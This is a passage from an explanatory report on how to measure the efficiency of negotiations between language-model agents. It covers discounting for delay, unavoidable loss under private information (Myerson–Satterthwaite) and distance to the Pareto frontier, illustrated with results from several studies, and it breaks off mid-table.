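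The pattern is clear, but the percentages can mislead. Together the four factors explained only 7% of the variation in total surplus and 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, so 66% of the explained variation in total surplus is less than 5% of all the variation in it. The analysis also leaves out impasses and loss-making contracts, where the tiers differed most, so it probably understates how much tier matters for the total. The 90% for patience is partly due to the wide range of patience that Liang and Xu chose to test, and a narrower range would have explained less.

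The split also depended on the company behind the model, which was not one of the four factors. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

### Adding the cost of delay

A discount factor expresses how much of a deal's value survives each further round. With a factor of 0.9, a party keeps 90% of the value for each round it waits. If b and s are the buyer's and seller's discount factors and they agree in round t, then

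value after delay = bᵗ⁻¹ × buyer's profit + sᵗ⁻¹ × seller's profit

Destroyed value is V, the surplus from an ideal deal reached immediately, minus the discounted surplus the pair obtains. Suppose a pair with low demand agrees on the ideal 40 units in round three, and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9 per round. After two rounds of delay, the deal is worth 0.9² × $961, or about $778, so delay has destroyed 19% of the surplus.

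When the two sides' discount factors differ, the loss also depends on who gets the surplus. If the buyer's factor is 0.4 and the seller's is 0.9, a buyer who receives the whole surplus in round three keeps 16% of its value, while a seller who receives it keeps 81%. An agent could therefore improve its pair's score by conceding more to the patient side, without agreeing any sooner. Reporting the number of rounds alongside the discounted loss helps distinguish faster agreement from a change in who gets the surplus.

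Liang and Xu's agents captured 95.4% of the available surplus before discounting and 66.2% after it. Delay destroyed the least (21%) when both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, and the most (34%) when the buyer's was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9. Ideal bargainers would also lose a little, because a seller who moves first may need a second round to learn the demand, but the benchmark's total loss was only 3.6%.

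Discounting can also reverse a ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Max both captured 98.7% of the surplus before discounting. Gemini took 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3% after discounting, the best result of the nine models. Qwen took 3.75 rounds and kept 50.8%, the worst.

The number of rounds may not reflect how long bargaining takes, however. When Liang and Xu raised GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from low to high, the number of rounds it needed fell from 2.95 to 2.53 and its discounted efficiency rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. But a model may take longer over each offer when it reasons more, so it may not reach a deal sooner even if it needs fewer rounds.

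### Is the discount factor a real cost?

The discount factors in Liang and Xu's prompts are extreme if they represent ordinary interest. If a firm's capital costs it 10% a year, a factor of 0.9 per round corresponds to more than a year between offers, and a factor of 0.4 to more than nine years. If each round took one day because a manager had to approve the offer, two extra rounds would cost the firm about 0.05% of the deal's value.

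Delay can cost far more than interest. A factory may stand idle, food may spoil, or the other side may find another partner. A discount factor can represent the risk of losing the partner as a chance that the talks break down before the next round. Liang and Xu mention this reading but don't rely on it, and nothing in their game ended the talks except the ten-round limit. Li and Wellman's item game did end at random in some rounds. Those breakdowns already appear in the log as impasses, so an evaluator who also discounted the deals that were reached for the same risk would count it twice.

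The measured loss depends heavily on the chosen discount factor. Liang and Xu calculate that their agents' extra rounds would destroy about 20% of the surplus at a factor of 0.9 and about 48% at 0.7. They also ran 540 negotiations with no mention of discounting or time pressure. The agents took 4.02 rounds, compared with 3.39 when both factors were 0.9, and captured about the same surplus before discounting. The delay destroyed no value in these negotiations because there was no discount factor.

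The delays still show a shortcoming in the agents. They took more than twice as many rounds as the benchmark, even though their prompts gave the exact formula by which waiting would shrink their payoffs. Comparing the two versions suggests that the formula made them hurry a little, but not nearly enough.

A firm may earn more by giving its agent a false discount factor. Liang and Xu compared the profits of a firm whose true factor was 0.9 when the prompt gave the factor as 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4. All nine models did best as sellers with the true figure, but as buyers five of them earned more with a lower one, which made them less patient than the firm. GPT-4o-mini gained the most, about $278 per negotiation. Some of these gains may be luck, since Liang and Xu picked the best of the three settings after seeing the results. But if a firm can tune the prompt's figure, that figure shouldn't also be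 used to measure the firm's losses. An evaluator should report the loss before discounting, record rounds and elapsed time, and then apply the principal's actual cost of waiting.

### When disagreement costs more than the missed deal

In the version of the item game where failure sets off a quarrel, an impasse destroys 29 points, 19 in missed gains and 10 in damage. This total doesn't depend on where the evaluator puts zero, but its percentage of the available surplus, V, does. If zero is the position before the negotiation, V is 19, the players end at −10, and the impasse destroys 153% of V. If zero is the outcome of the quarrel, V is 29, the players end at 0, and the impasse destroys 100% of V. If the players quarrel first and then agree on (10, 9), they destroy 10 points, which is 53% of V in the first case and 34% in the second.

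A worse error is to mix the two zero points. An evaluator who takes V = 19 from the peaceful version of the game and scores every impasse as zero will record a loss of 19 and leave out the damage from the fight.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested models on the Bargaining Table, a game in which disagreement destroys value. Two players each have a square on a board that also holds discs of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree about a disc, the player it was assigned to receives its value. If they disagree, nobody receives it and each player loses 20% of its value. Disagreement over a five-point disc therefore destroys seven points, the five that nobody receives and the one that each player loses.

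The human results come from 93 students who played ten fixed boards for Mizrahi, Zuckerman and Laufer (2020), in *Using a Stochastic Agent Model to Optimize Performance*. Assigning every disc to the nearer square gives each player 52 points over the ten boards. Any other set of assignments without a dispute gives the same total, so V is 104. Aharon and colleagues' totals then translate into destroyed value as follows:

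| Blue player | Orange player | Blue's points | Orange's points | Destroyed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Student | 23.8 | 27.6 | 52.5 |
| Language model | Student | 29.1 | 31.7 | 43.2 |
| Cooperative program | Student | 31.7 | 33.9 | 38.4 |
| Greedy program | Student | 37.5 | −11.1 | 77.6 |
| Greedy program | Greedy program | −20.8 | −20.8 | 145.6 |

The cooperative program always assigns a disc to the nearer square, and the greedy program claims every disc. The students never played against the programs or the language model. Aharon and colleagues instead paired the students' recorded choices with these new opponents, which is reasonable because both sides choose at the same time and the students saw no results between boards.

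Two students destroyed half of the available value. The language model did better with the same partners, and Aharon and colleagues liken its play to that of the cooperative program. But when the model played orange, the pair earned 61.3 points in total, compared with 75.7 when the cooperative program played orange.

Ranking the blue players in the table by their own points would put the greedy program first, even though it destroyed the most value with a student. Own points can also hide an improvement. The smaller of two GPT-oss models, OpenAI's open-weight family, earned 28.5 points as blue and left its student partners with 18.8. The larger one also earned 28.5, but its partners got 32.0, and destroyed value was 43.4 points instead of 56.7. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff lowered the smaller model's score to 25.3 and the larger one's to 27.3.

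Two greedy programs destroy 140% of the available value, because they get none of the 104 points and lose 41.6 in penalties. The game has no option to walk away, so the evaluator must again choose the baseline. The students captured 49% of the available value measured from a score of zero, and 64% measured from the worst case, in which every disc is contested.

Like the discount factor, the 20% penalty is an assumption built into the experiment. It accounts for 15 of the 52.5 points that pairs of students destroyed, and the other 37.5 are the value of the discs they fought over. An evaluator can't simply recalculate the loss for a harsher penalty, because players may contest fewer discs when the penalty is higher. Mizrahi and colleagues cite an experiment that varied the penalty from 10% to 90%, and total payoffs still fell as it rose.

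## How much loss private information makes unavoidable

Destroyed value compares the parties' total value with that of the best deal someone who knew both sides' valuations could have picked. Negotiators rarely know each other's valuations, and they have reason to hide their own. A buyer willing to pay $80 gains by pretending to be willing to pay only $60, and a seller gains by overstating its costs. Sometimes both exaggerate so much that they miss a deal that would have helped both, so even ideal bargainers can't avoid some loss.

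Economists call the full-information total the first-best. The second-best is the highest expected total that any negotiation rules can produce when each party has private information and acts in its own interest. The difference between them is the unavoidable loss.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller who owns one object and a buyer who may want it. They made these assumptions:

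- Each party knows its own valuation but sees the other's as a random draw, independent of its own.
- Each valuation can fall anywhere in some interval, and the two intervals overlap, so a gain from trade is possible but not certain.
- Both parties are risk neutral, and an extra dollar is always worth the same to them.
- Either party can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
- No outsider contributes money.

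Under these conditions, no negotiation rules have an equilibrium in which trade occurs exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

The theorem covers every protocol, including free conversation, because of an argument called the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both parties for their valuations in confidence, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and impose the result. If a party could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, so the original play would not have been an equilibrium. A proof therefore only needs to cover schemes in which both parties report honestly.

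To see why such a scheme needs a subsidy, suppose a mediator wants trade whenever the buyer's value b exceeds the seller's cost s. If the buyer's report affects the price it pays, the buyer will understate its value. The mediator can prevent this by charging the buyer s, whatever the buyer reports, which gives the buyer the whole gain, b − s. To keep the seller honest, the mediator must likewise pay it b, so the seller also receives b − s. Together they receive twice the gain from the trade, and the mediator must cover the difference. With b = 0.8 and s = 0.3, the mediator collects 0.3, pays out 0.8 and loses 0.5.

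Suppose both valuations are uniform between 0 and 1, so every value in that range is equally likely. The average gain from efficient trade is then 1/6 per pair, counting pairs with nothing to gain as zero, and the mediator loses the same amount on average. It can't recover this through an entry fee, because a buyer with a value of zero expects no gain and would refuse to pay. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other payment scheme works with a smaller average subsidy.

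The conditions matter when designing a test, because a test with only a few possible valuations may have no unavoidable loss. Suppose the seller's cost is equally likely to be 1 or 4, and the buyer's value 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then achieves the first-best, because the only pair willing to trade at that price is the only pair that can gain from trade. The assumption about money matters too. Garratt and Pycia (2014) showed in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade can be possible if people want the object more as they become richer.

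### A game in which 44% of good deals fail

Chatterjee and Samuelson analyzed a simple bargaining game in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). The buyer and seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise they don't trade. With both valuations uniform between 0 and 1, one equilibrium is:

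- seller's ask = ⅔s + ¼
- buyer's bid = ⅔b + 1/12

The bid reaches the ask only if the buyer's value b exceeds the seller's cost s by at least ¼. A buyer with value 0.8 bids 0.617 and a seller with cost 0.3 asks 0.45, so they trade at 0.533. A buyer with value 0.6 bids 0.483 and a seller with cost 0.4 asks 0.517, so they don't trade and lose a possible gain of 0.2.

Half of all pairs could gain from trading, but only 9/32 of all pairs trade, so 7/16 (44%) of the feasible trades fail. These are the least valuable trades. They would have gained 0.12 on average, compared with 0.5 for completed trades. The average gain over all pairs is therefore 9/64 (0.141), only 15.6% less than the 1/6 (0.167) they would get if every feasible trade went through.

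Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that this equilibrium is second-best, meaning that no equilibrium of any other game would produce a higher average total. An impasse rate of 44% is therefore consistent with ideal bargaining here, although it would look poor against a target of zero.

Suppose learned agents average 0.12 in the same game. They lose 28% of the first-best, of which 15.6 percentage points are unavoidable and 12.4 avoidable. This split applies only to averages over many negotiations. Any one of the small trades could have gone through, but self-interested bargainers can't complete all of them, because buyers with high values would then pretend to have low ones.

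### Honest agents can beat the second-best

The second-best is a limit for parties who pursue their own interest, and learned agents may not always do so. Here is what happens in the sealed-price game when one or both parties simply submit their true valuations:

| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total | Share of first-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 100% |
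| Bids ⅔ of its value | Honest | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0.148 | 89% |
| Equilibrium bid | Equilibrium ask | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 | 84% |

Two agents that honestly report their values capture all the gains from trade. But a buyer facing an honest seller does best by bidding two thirds of its value, which raises its own gain by a third and cuts the seller's by more than half. Their combined gain is still 5% above the second-best. A score above 100% of the second-best can therefore mean that an agent is giving away information its principal would want to keep private.

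Agents can also do far worse than the second-best while playing an equilibrium. If the buyer always bids 0 and the seller always asks 1, they never trade, yet neither can gain by changing only its own price. In another equilibrium, trade happens only at a fixed price of ½. Each party submits ½ if it would gain at that price and otherwise submits a price that rules out trade, which yields 75% of the first-best. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria for the uniform case, with efficiencies ranging from second-best to zero.

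People seem to avoid the worst of these equilibria. In eight experiments reported in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, subjects captured a large part of the gains and behaved roughly as in the linear equilibrium. That supports using the linear equilibrium as a benchmark for people, but agents trained in self-play could settle on a different equilibrium.

### Calculating the unavoidable loss for a test

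The 15.6% figure applies only to uniform valuations on the same range. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that, for any independent valuations, the second-best is at least half the first-best. They also found distributions for which the ratio comes arbitrarily close to half. In these examples most buyers have very low values and most sellers have very high costs, so gains are rare.

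The guarantee is stronger when the distributions of valuations are restricted. *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2026) proves that the second-best is at least 72.5% of the first-best if the buyer's distribution has a monotone hazard rate. Roughly, this means that as the price rises in small steps, a buyer who is still interested never becomes less likely to drop out at the next step. If each side has only two possible valuations, the guarantee rises to 8/9, or about 89%.

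An evaluator who chose the distributions can compute the second-best instead of relying on these worst cases. With a finite list of valuations, this is a linear program, which standard software can solve. The solution gives a probability of trade for every pair of valuations, chosen to maximize the expected gain. Buyers with higher values must trade at least as often as those with lower ones, and sellers with higher costs no more often than those with lower ones. The payments that give both sides a reason to report their valuations truthfully must also not require a subsidy.

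This calculation can change how an evaluator interprets a deal rate. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five language models with private price limits. They mention the theorem as context for the gains that even their strongest agents missed, and they measure allocative efficiency by the deal rate. For a Craigslist item listed at $100, they draw the seller's minimum price uniformly from $30 to $45 and the buyer's maximum uniformly from $20 to $105.

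With those ranges, second-best bargainers trade only if the gain is at least $7.19. They miss 11% of the feasible deals but lose only 1.1% of the value. A deal rate of 89% on such an item is therefore consistent with good bargaining, but a loss of 10% of the value would suggest poor bargaining. The calculation assumes that both sides know the two ranges, but the agents could look up only the item's past prices, so private information may account for somewhat more of their loss.

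### Used cars: private information explains little of the loss

Evaluators of real negotiations usually can't observe how much each side values the item. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, estimated these valuations from about 265,000 attempts to sell used cars at six American wholesale auction houses between 2007 and 2010. The seller of each car sets a secret minimum price before the auction. If the highest bid falls short, the auction house usually relays offers between the seller and the highest bidder by phone until one of them accepts or quits.

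Larsen estimated the distribution of buyers' values from the auction prices. For sellers' values, he used their responses to the auction price, which serves as the first offer. A seller who accepts it values the car at no more than that price, and one who quits values it at no less. A seller who makes a counteroffer could value the car at more or less than the price, so Larsen could only bound the distribution of sellers' values. He then estimated which pairs actually traded and compared them with the pairs that would trade under the first-best and the second-best. The method doesn't require a full model of how people bargain.

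His results for the 133,523 attempts to sell cars owned by dealers were:

| | Average gain per negotiation | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| First-best | $2,442–5,045 | 82–87% |
| Second-best | $2,397–5,029 | 70–83% |
| Actual bargaining | $1,993–3,933 | 65% |

Larsen (2019), in *The losses from failed negotiations*, reports that about 35% of negotiations over cars at auction failed. Across cars sold by dealers and by large institutions such as banks and rental companies, 17% to 24% of negotiations failed even though the buyer valued the car more than the seller did, so at least about half of the failures were missed opportunities. These missed deals wasted 12% to 23% of the available gains. For dealers' cars, the loss was $422 to $1,139 per negotiation, more than the roughly $300 in fees that the two sides pay the auction house.

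Private information makes only $9 to $59 of that loss unavoidable. That is at most 14% of the total, taking the highest estimate of the unavoidable loss and the lowest estimate of the total loss. As in the Craigslist example, second-best bargainers would miss some sales, but mostly ones with little to gain. The unavoidable loss is small because most sellers value their cars well below what the buyers would pay, so the parties seldom need to find out whether a sale could benefit them both.

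The remaining $377 to $1,123 is avoidable in principle, but it isn't necessarily the negotiators' fault. Larsen suggests that they may be playing a poor equilibrium, or that alternating offers may be an inefficient protocol. There may also be no practical protocol that could reach the second-best, since the ideal rules require everyone to know the distributions of values and to understand why honesty is in their interest. All of these problems stem from private information, though the theorem doesn't make them inevitable.

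Some evidence suggests that handling the same negotiations better would lead to more deals. In *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, Larsen, Lu and Zhang found that the best mediators in phone negotiations of this kind were 22% more likely to close a deal than the worst, largely because they helped the parties agree faster.

The figures also depend on who bargains. Larsen estimates that if sellers negotiated with a random bidder instead of the highest one, the loss would be 39% to 45% of the available gains. The 12% to 23% range is therefore a useful reference for this market, but learned agents in other settings shouldn't be held to it.

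### Which benchmark to use

The loss an evaluator attributes to the agents depends on the choice of benchmark. Suppose valuations are again uniform between 0 and 1, but the seller names one price and the buyer can only accept or refuse. In equilibrium, a seller with cost s asks (1 + s)/2 and the buyer accepts any price below its value. Suppose a learned seller uses this formula with a buyer that refuses to pay more than 80% of its value. Their average total gain is 0.076. The seller would earn the most from this buyer by asking (0.8 + s)/2 whenever s is below 0.8.

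| Benchmark | Average total gain | Share the pair captures | Causes of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | 0.167 | 46% | Private information, the protocol, the stubborn buyer, the seller's pricing |
| Second-best | 0.141 | 54% | The protocol, the stubborn buyer, the seller's pricing |
| Equilibrium of this protocol | 0.125 | 61% | The stubborn buyer, the seller's pricing |
| Seller's best policy with this buyer | 0.113 | 67% | The seller's pricing |

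The pair loses 54% of the first-best. Private information accounts for 16 percentage points, the single-offer rule for 9, the buyer's stubbornness for 7 and the seller's pricing for 22. An evaluator who compared the pair only with the first-best would attribute all 54 points to the agents.

The first-best is still the right benchmark for measuring how much value was at stake, and it requires no theory of how people bargain. The second-best is more useful to someone who can change the rules as well as the agents, such as a marketplace operator, but it is too strict a benchmark for agents that have to use a bad protocol.

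Comparing agents with an equilibrium of the protocol, as Liang and Xu do in their supply-chain game, removes that unfairness. But the evaluator must then justify the choice of equilibrium, since nobody ever trades in some equilibria of the sealed-price game. Larsen notes that theorists have no general description of the equilibria for alternating offers with private information on both sides.

The best policy for a known partner is the fairest standard for a single agent, because it leaves out everything the agent couldn't change. The evaluator has to know exactly how the partner behaves, so the standard suits simulated partners like those in TERMS-Bench, and its results apply only to them. It also counts only the agent's own payoff. The learned seller earns an average of 0.045 out of a possible 0.053, or 84%, although the pair captures only 67% of the total payoff that the best policy would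 produce. With another partner, the policy that earns the agent the most could lower the total, and an agent that created more value by conceding more would appear to have made a mistake.

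## Measuring distance from the Pareto frontier

Destroyed value makes sense only if the parties' payoffs share a unit. The Pareto frontier, the set of all efficient outcomes, does not require a shared unit, because an evaluator can find it from each party's ranking of the outcomes alone.

### Finding the frontier

With two parties and a manageable number of deals, the evaluator can list every deal with both payoffs. The evaluator sorts the list by A's payoff, from highest to lowest, and breaks ties by putting the deal that pays B more first. The evaluator then goes down the list and keeps each deal that pays B more than every deal above it.

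In the item game, (10, 9) comes first and stays. The other deals that give A ten or seven points give B at most nine, so they drop out. The next deal, (6, 10), stays. B can't get more than ten points, so no later deal can stay, and the frontier consists of these two deals.

*Mind or Message?* finds its frontier by enumerating every possible deal. Its negotiations cover five issues with five options each, which makes 3,125 deals, and each added issue multiplies that number. The largest scenario at the 2011 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition had 390,625 deals (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013, *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*). Three years later, the same competition used scenarios with 10⁵⁰ deals, too many for any computer to list (Aydoğan, Jonker and colleagues, *A Baseline for Non-Linear Bilateral Negotiations*).

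Allowing lotteries over deals changes the frontier. In the item game it becomes the straight line from (6, 10) to (10, 9), because the players can reach any point on that line by randomizing between the two deals with suitable odds. Lotteries can also remove a deal from the frontier. One scenario in the 2011 competition, Nice or Die, had only three possible deals, worth (0.16, 1), (0.3, 0.3) and (1, 0.16). All three are efficient if the players must pick one. But a coin toss between the two lopsided deals gives each player 0.58 on average, almost twice what the even deal gives.

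When lotteries are allowed, an evaluator can often find the frontier without listing every deal. One way is to give each party a weight and find the deal with the highest weighted total. If a party's payoff is the sum of its payoffs on each issue, the evaluator can settle the issues one at a time. In the item game, the book goes to A unless B's weight is more than four times A's, so varying the weights finds both efficient deals. But this method never finds the even deal in Nice or Die, because one of the lopsided deals always has a higher weighted total.

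Some evaluators compute only one point on the frontier. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) uses linear programming to find a single efficient allocation in a game where players trade chips they value differently. This gives an upper bound to compare results with but doesn't show which other outcomes were efficient.

### Three measures

Once the evaluator has the frontier, there are three common ways to compare deals with it:

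- frontier share = deals on the frontier ÷ all deals reached
- distance to the frontier = the smallest value of √[(a − a′)² + (b − b′)²], where (a, b) is the deal reached and (a′, b′) is any outcome on the frontier
- largest harmless gain = the biggest increase in total payoff from switching to an outcome that leaves nobody worse off

The split worth (7, 6) and a far worse deal worth (3, 1) both count as misses in the frontier share, so it is a coarse measure when there are many possible deals. In *Mind or Message?*, only one of 154 deals (0.7%) was on the frontier, about the same rate as picking at random from the deals that both sides would accept (1.1%). Yet the agents' deals destroyed 3.7 percentage points less of the available value than random ones (95% interval 2.4 to 5.1), an improvement that the frontier share did not detect.

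Distance does register near misses, but it can point in the wrong direction. Here are the distances from (7, 6):

| Efficient outcome | Change for A | Change for B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 10) | −1 | +4 | 4.12 |
| (10, 9) | +3 | +3 | 4.24 |
| Lottery worth about (7.9, 9.5) | +0.9 | +3.5 | 3.64 |

The nearest efficient deal is (6, 10), which A would have good reason to refuse because it leaves A worse off than the split did. The deal that helps both players, (10, 9), is slightly farther away. If the rules allow lotteries, the nearest outcome is a 47% chance of (10, 9) and a 53% chance of (6, 10), which is better for both players than the split. Allowing lotteries therefore shortens the measured distance by 12% and changes the nearest outcome from one that hurts A to one that helps A, even though the players made the same deal.

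The largest harmless gain is measured only over changes that both players could accept. For the split, it is six points, from switching to (10, 9). Allowing lotteries does not change it here.

### Which measures survive a change of units

Suppose the evaluator multiplies B's payoffs by ten, as if switching from dollars to dimes. The split is now worth (7, 60), and the efficient deals are worth (10, 90) and (6, 100). The nearest efficient deal is (10, 90), at a distance of 30.1, compared with 40.0 for (6, 100). Rescaling has changed which efficient deal is nearest, even though the negotiation is the same.

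Changing B's units, for example from dollars to dimes, doesn't change the frontier share, because B's preferences between deals stay the same and so the same deals are efficient.

Changing the units doesn't affect which switches are harmless, but it does affect the size of the largest harmless gain. Here the gain from moving to (10, 9) rises from 3 + 3 = 6 to 3 + 30 = 33. If several switches are harmless, a change of units can also alter which one counts as largest. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting the most that each party could gain without hurting the other, as a percentage of that party's best possible gain over disagreement. For the split, this is 30% for each party, whatever the units. The two figures can come from different deals, so the parties may not be able to get both gains at once.

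Many evaluators correct the distance measure in a similar way, by rescaling each party's payoffs so that disagreement is 0 and the party's best deal is 1. The split then becomes (0.7, 0.6) whatever the original units, and its distance to the frontier is 0.41. But the nearest efficient deal is still the one that hurts A. Rescaling also gives the full range of A's payoffs the same weight as B's, even if A has thousands of dollars at stake and B has ten.

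Even rescaled distances are hard to compare across scenarios. Baarslag and colleagues calculated the average distance to the frontier over all possible deals in each scenario of the 2011 final. The average was 0.492 in a negotiation over groceries and 0.121 in one over buying a company. A program whose deals averaged 0.12 would have done well in the first and no better than picking deals at random in the second.

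### What the frontier misses

A deal can be efficient and still give one side almost nothing. Suppose that in the item game A valued the book at one point, each hat at three and each ball at one, with B's values unchanged. If A takes everything, the payoffs are (10, 0). This deal is on the frontier because A would lose something by giving up any item. It also destroys value, because if A gave B the balls, A would lose three points and B would gain nine.

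When two parties bargain only over a price, every acceptable price is efficient. If a seller will take anything above $40 and a buyer will pay anything below $60, then raising the price from $41 to $59 helps the seller exactly as much as it hurts the buyer. The frontier share is 100% at any price in that range, so it gives no information beyond the deal rate.

Nice or Die has the same problem, since all three of its possible deals are efficient. The finalists' average payoffs there still ranged from 0.137 to 0.571. The lowest average was below the 0.16 that the worst possible deal pays, so some of that program's negotiations must have ended without a deal.

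*From Chats to Markets* measures fairness as well as distance from the frontier. Claude reached the frontier, within a 5% tolerance, in 21.2% of tasks, the highest rate of any model, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4. On a combined test of efficiency and fairness, Claude scored 8.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 8.1%. The gap narrowed because Claude's deals were often lopsided.

### When a "Pareto gap" is something else

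Some papers use the frontier's name for a shortfall in total value. Singh (2026), in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, which describes a system that recommends deals to negotiators, defines the "Pareto gap" as

(W* − total payoff) ÷ W*

where W* is the highest total that any deal reaches. This is destroyed value as a share of what was available. For (6, 10) in the item game, it is (19 − 16) ÷ 19, or 16%, even though the deal is efficient. Moving to (10, 9) would raise the total by three points but cost B one.

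A deal with a gap of zero is efficient, because making one party better off without hurting another would raise the total above its maximum, but a positive gap shows that a deal is inefficient only if the parties can pay each other freely. *From Chats to Markets* draws its frontier as if they can, using the line where the buyer's and seller's gains add up to the maximum.

A reader who sees "Pareto gap" in a results table should check the formula before comparing it with another paper's figures.

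### From competitions to language models

Frontier measures became common in research on negotiating software well before language models. *Genius* (Lin, Kraus and colleagues, 2012) presents a platform that plots every possible deal, marks the frontier, and shows how far each offer falls from it. The platform needs both sides' preferences to do this, so the frontier is visible to researchers but not to the negotiating programs. When 51 students revised their programs using these tools, average payoffs in a job negotiation rose only slightly, from 517 to 525 for employers and from 490 to 505 for candidates.

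The yearly competitions ran on this platform. Aydoğan and colleagues analyzed the 2014 entries and found that a program called Agent M came slightly closer to the frontier than one called Gangster, but Gangster earned more for itself. Closeness to the frontier depends on both negotiators' payoffs, so a firm choosing an agent to represent it might still prefer Gangster.

Lewis and colleagues brought the frontier share to neural networks that negotiate in English. They counted only the dialogues that ended in a deal, which makes a large difference to their results with human partners. The last column below multiplies the first two to give the share of all dialogues that ended in an efficient deal:

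| Negotiator | Reached a deal | Efficient, of deals | Efficient, of all dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | 76.5% | 66.2% | 50.6% |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.3% | 69.1% | 46.5% |
| With planning | 72.1% | 78.3% | 56.5% |
| With both | 57.2% | 82.4% | 47.1% |
| Two people | 80.1% | 76.9% | 61.6% |

The model that combines both kinds of training with planning looks the most efficient if only deals count, more efficient even than people. Over all dialogues, it falls behind the model that only imitates people, because many of its dialogues end in impasse.

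An evaluator should also count impasses in the other two measures, treating each one as an outcome that gives each party its disagreement payoff. In a feasible negotiation, some deal is better for everyone than an impasse, so the impasse is off the frontier. In the item game, its distance is 11.7 points and its largest harmless gain is 19. If failure sets off the quarrel that takes five points from each player, those figures rise to 18.6 and 29. If every possible deal would leave someone worse off than the impasse, the impasse is on the frontier and both figures are zero.

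The average over deals alone is still useful because it describes the quality of the deals an agent reaches, but it has to appear beside the impasse rate.

### When negotiators know what the other side wants

Deals may be inefficient because neither side knows what the other values. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* by telling language models their partner's priorities.

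Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car. They had to settle ten terms, including the price, delivery date, trade-in value, model, color and warranty. Each side had private weights for these terms, and the weights changed at random between negotiations. An informed agent also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible, with advice on how to use it. Each condition had 100 negotiations. Payoffs ranged from 0 for walking away to 1 for a party's ideal contract.

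In the first experiment, the researchers varied who received the list:

| Who was informed | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller raised the buyer's payoff by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044, and more negotiations failed. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, showed the same pattern, although its seller's payoff fell by less.

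Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to read the agents' written reasoning and found that the agents had understood the information. By the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers identified the seller's priorities with an accuracy above 0.7. But informed sellers mostly used what they knew to accommodate the buyer. When the two sides wanted different options on terms such as the car model or warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the car model or interior didn't get a noticeably higher price in return. For sedans, the final price followed the first price anyone mentioned much more closely than it followed either side's interest in price.

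In the second experiment, some agents had to write out a trade before every offer, naming something to concede and something to demand in return. Here the researchers measured the distance to the frontier and also to the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. Both distances cover only negotiations that ended in a deal:

| Condition | Distance to frontier | Distance to Nash solution | No deal |
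|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 0.084 | 0.240 | 5% |
| Uninformed, with trade plan | 0.095 | 0.255 | 5% |
| Informed | 0.053 | 0.228 | 13% |
| Informed, with trade plan | 0.058 | 0.207 | 20% |

Informing both sides brought their deals 37% closer to the frontier, a difference of more than three standard errors. But it barely moved the deals toward the Nash solution, and they still favored the buyer.

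The trade plan made no clear difference to either distance. In one negotiation, the buyer proposed a sensible trade, offering a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied with another sensible trade that undid the first, offering accessories if the allowance went back down to $5,000.

These distances leave out the impasses, all of which were failures. A deal that helped both sides was always available, because their limits overlapped on every term and walking away gave each side no more than the worst contract within its own limits. Cosentino and colleagues don't report how far an impasse was from the frontier. Suppose it was 0.7, a little less than the distance from walking away to the average deal made without information. The average distance over all negotiations would then rise from 0.11 without information to 0.14 with it, and information would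 appear to do harm.

That reversal depends on the gap between impasse rates of 5% for uninformed pairs and 13% for informed ones, which may be partly chance. In the first experiment, the same two setups had rates of 13% and 14%. Combining both experiments gives 9% for uninformed pairs and 13.5% for informed ones, which puts both averages at about 0.14. For Qwen, the extra failures could therefore cancel out the better deals. The case for information is stronger with DeepSeek-R1. Its deals also moved closer to the frontier with information, from 0.109 to 0.074, and its combined impasse rate was 9.5% either way.

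## Separating how much was gained from who gained it

Destroyed value and the frontier measures describe what the parties achieved together. A firm that sends an agent to negotiate usually tracks the agent's own average gain instead, which reinforcement-learning researchers call its return. An agent's return can be low because it often fails to reach agreement, because its deals create little value, or because its partners take most of the value its deals create.

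### Three factors in one number

If an impasse counts as a gain of zero, the return splits exactly into three factors:

return = agreement rate × average surplus per deal × own share

Own share here is the agent's total gain divided by the total surplus of all its deals. Multiplying the factors cancels the number of deals and the total surplus, leaving the agent's total gain divided by the number of negotiations.

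Suppose agents H and K each go through 100 negotiations, with $100 available in each.

| | Agent H | Agent K |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 80% | 100% |
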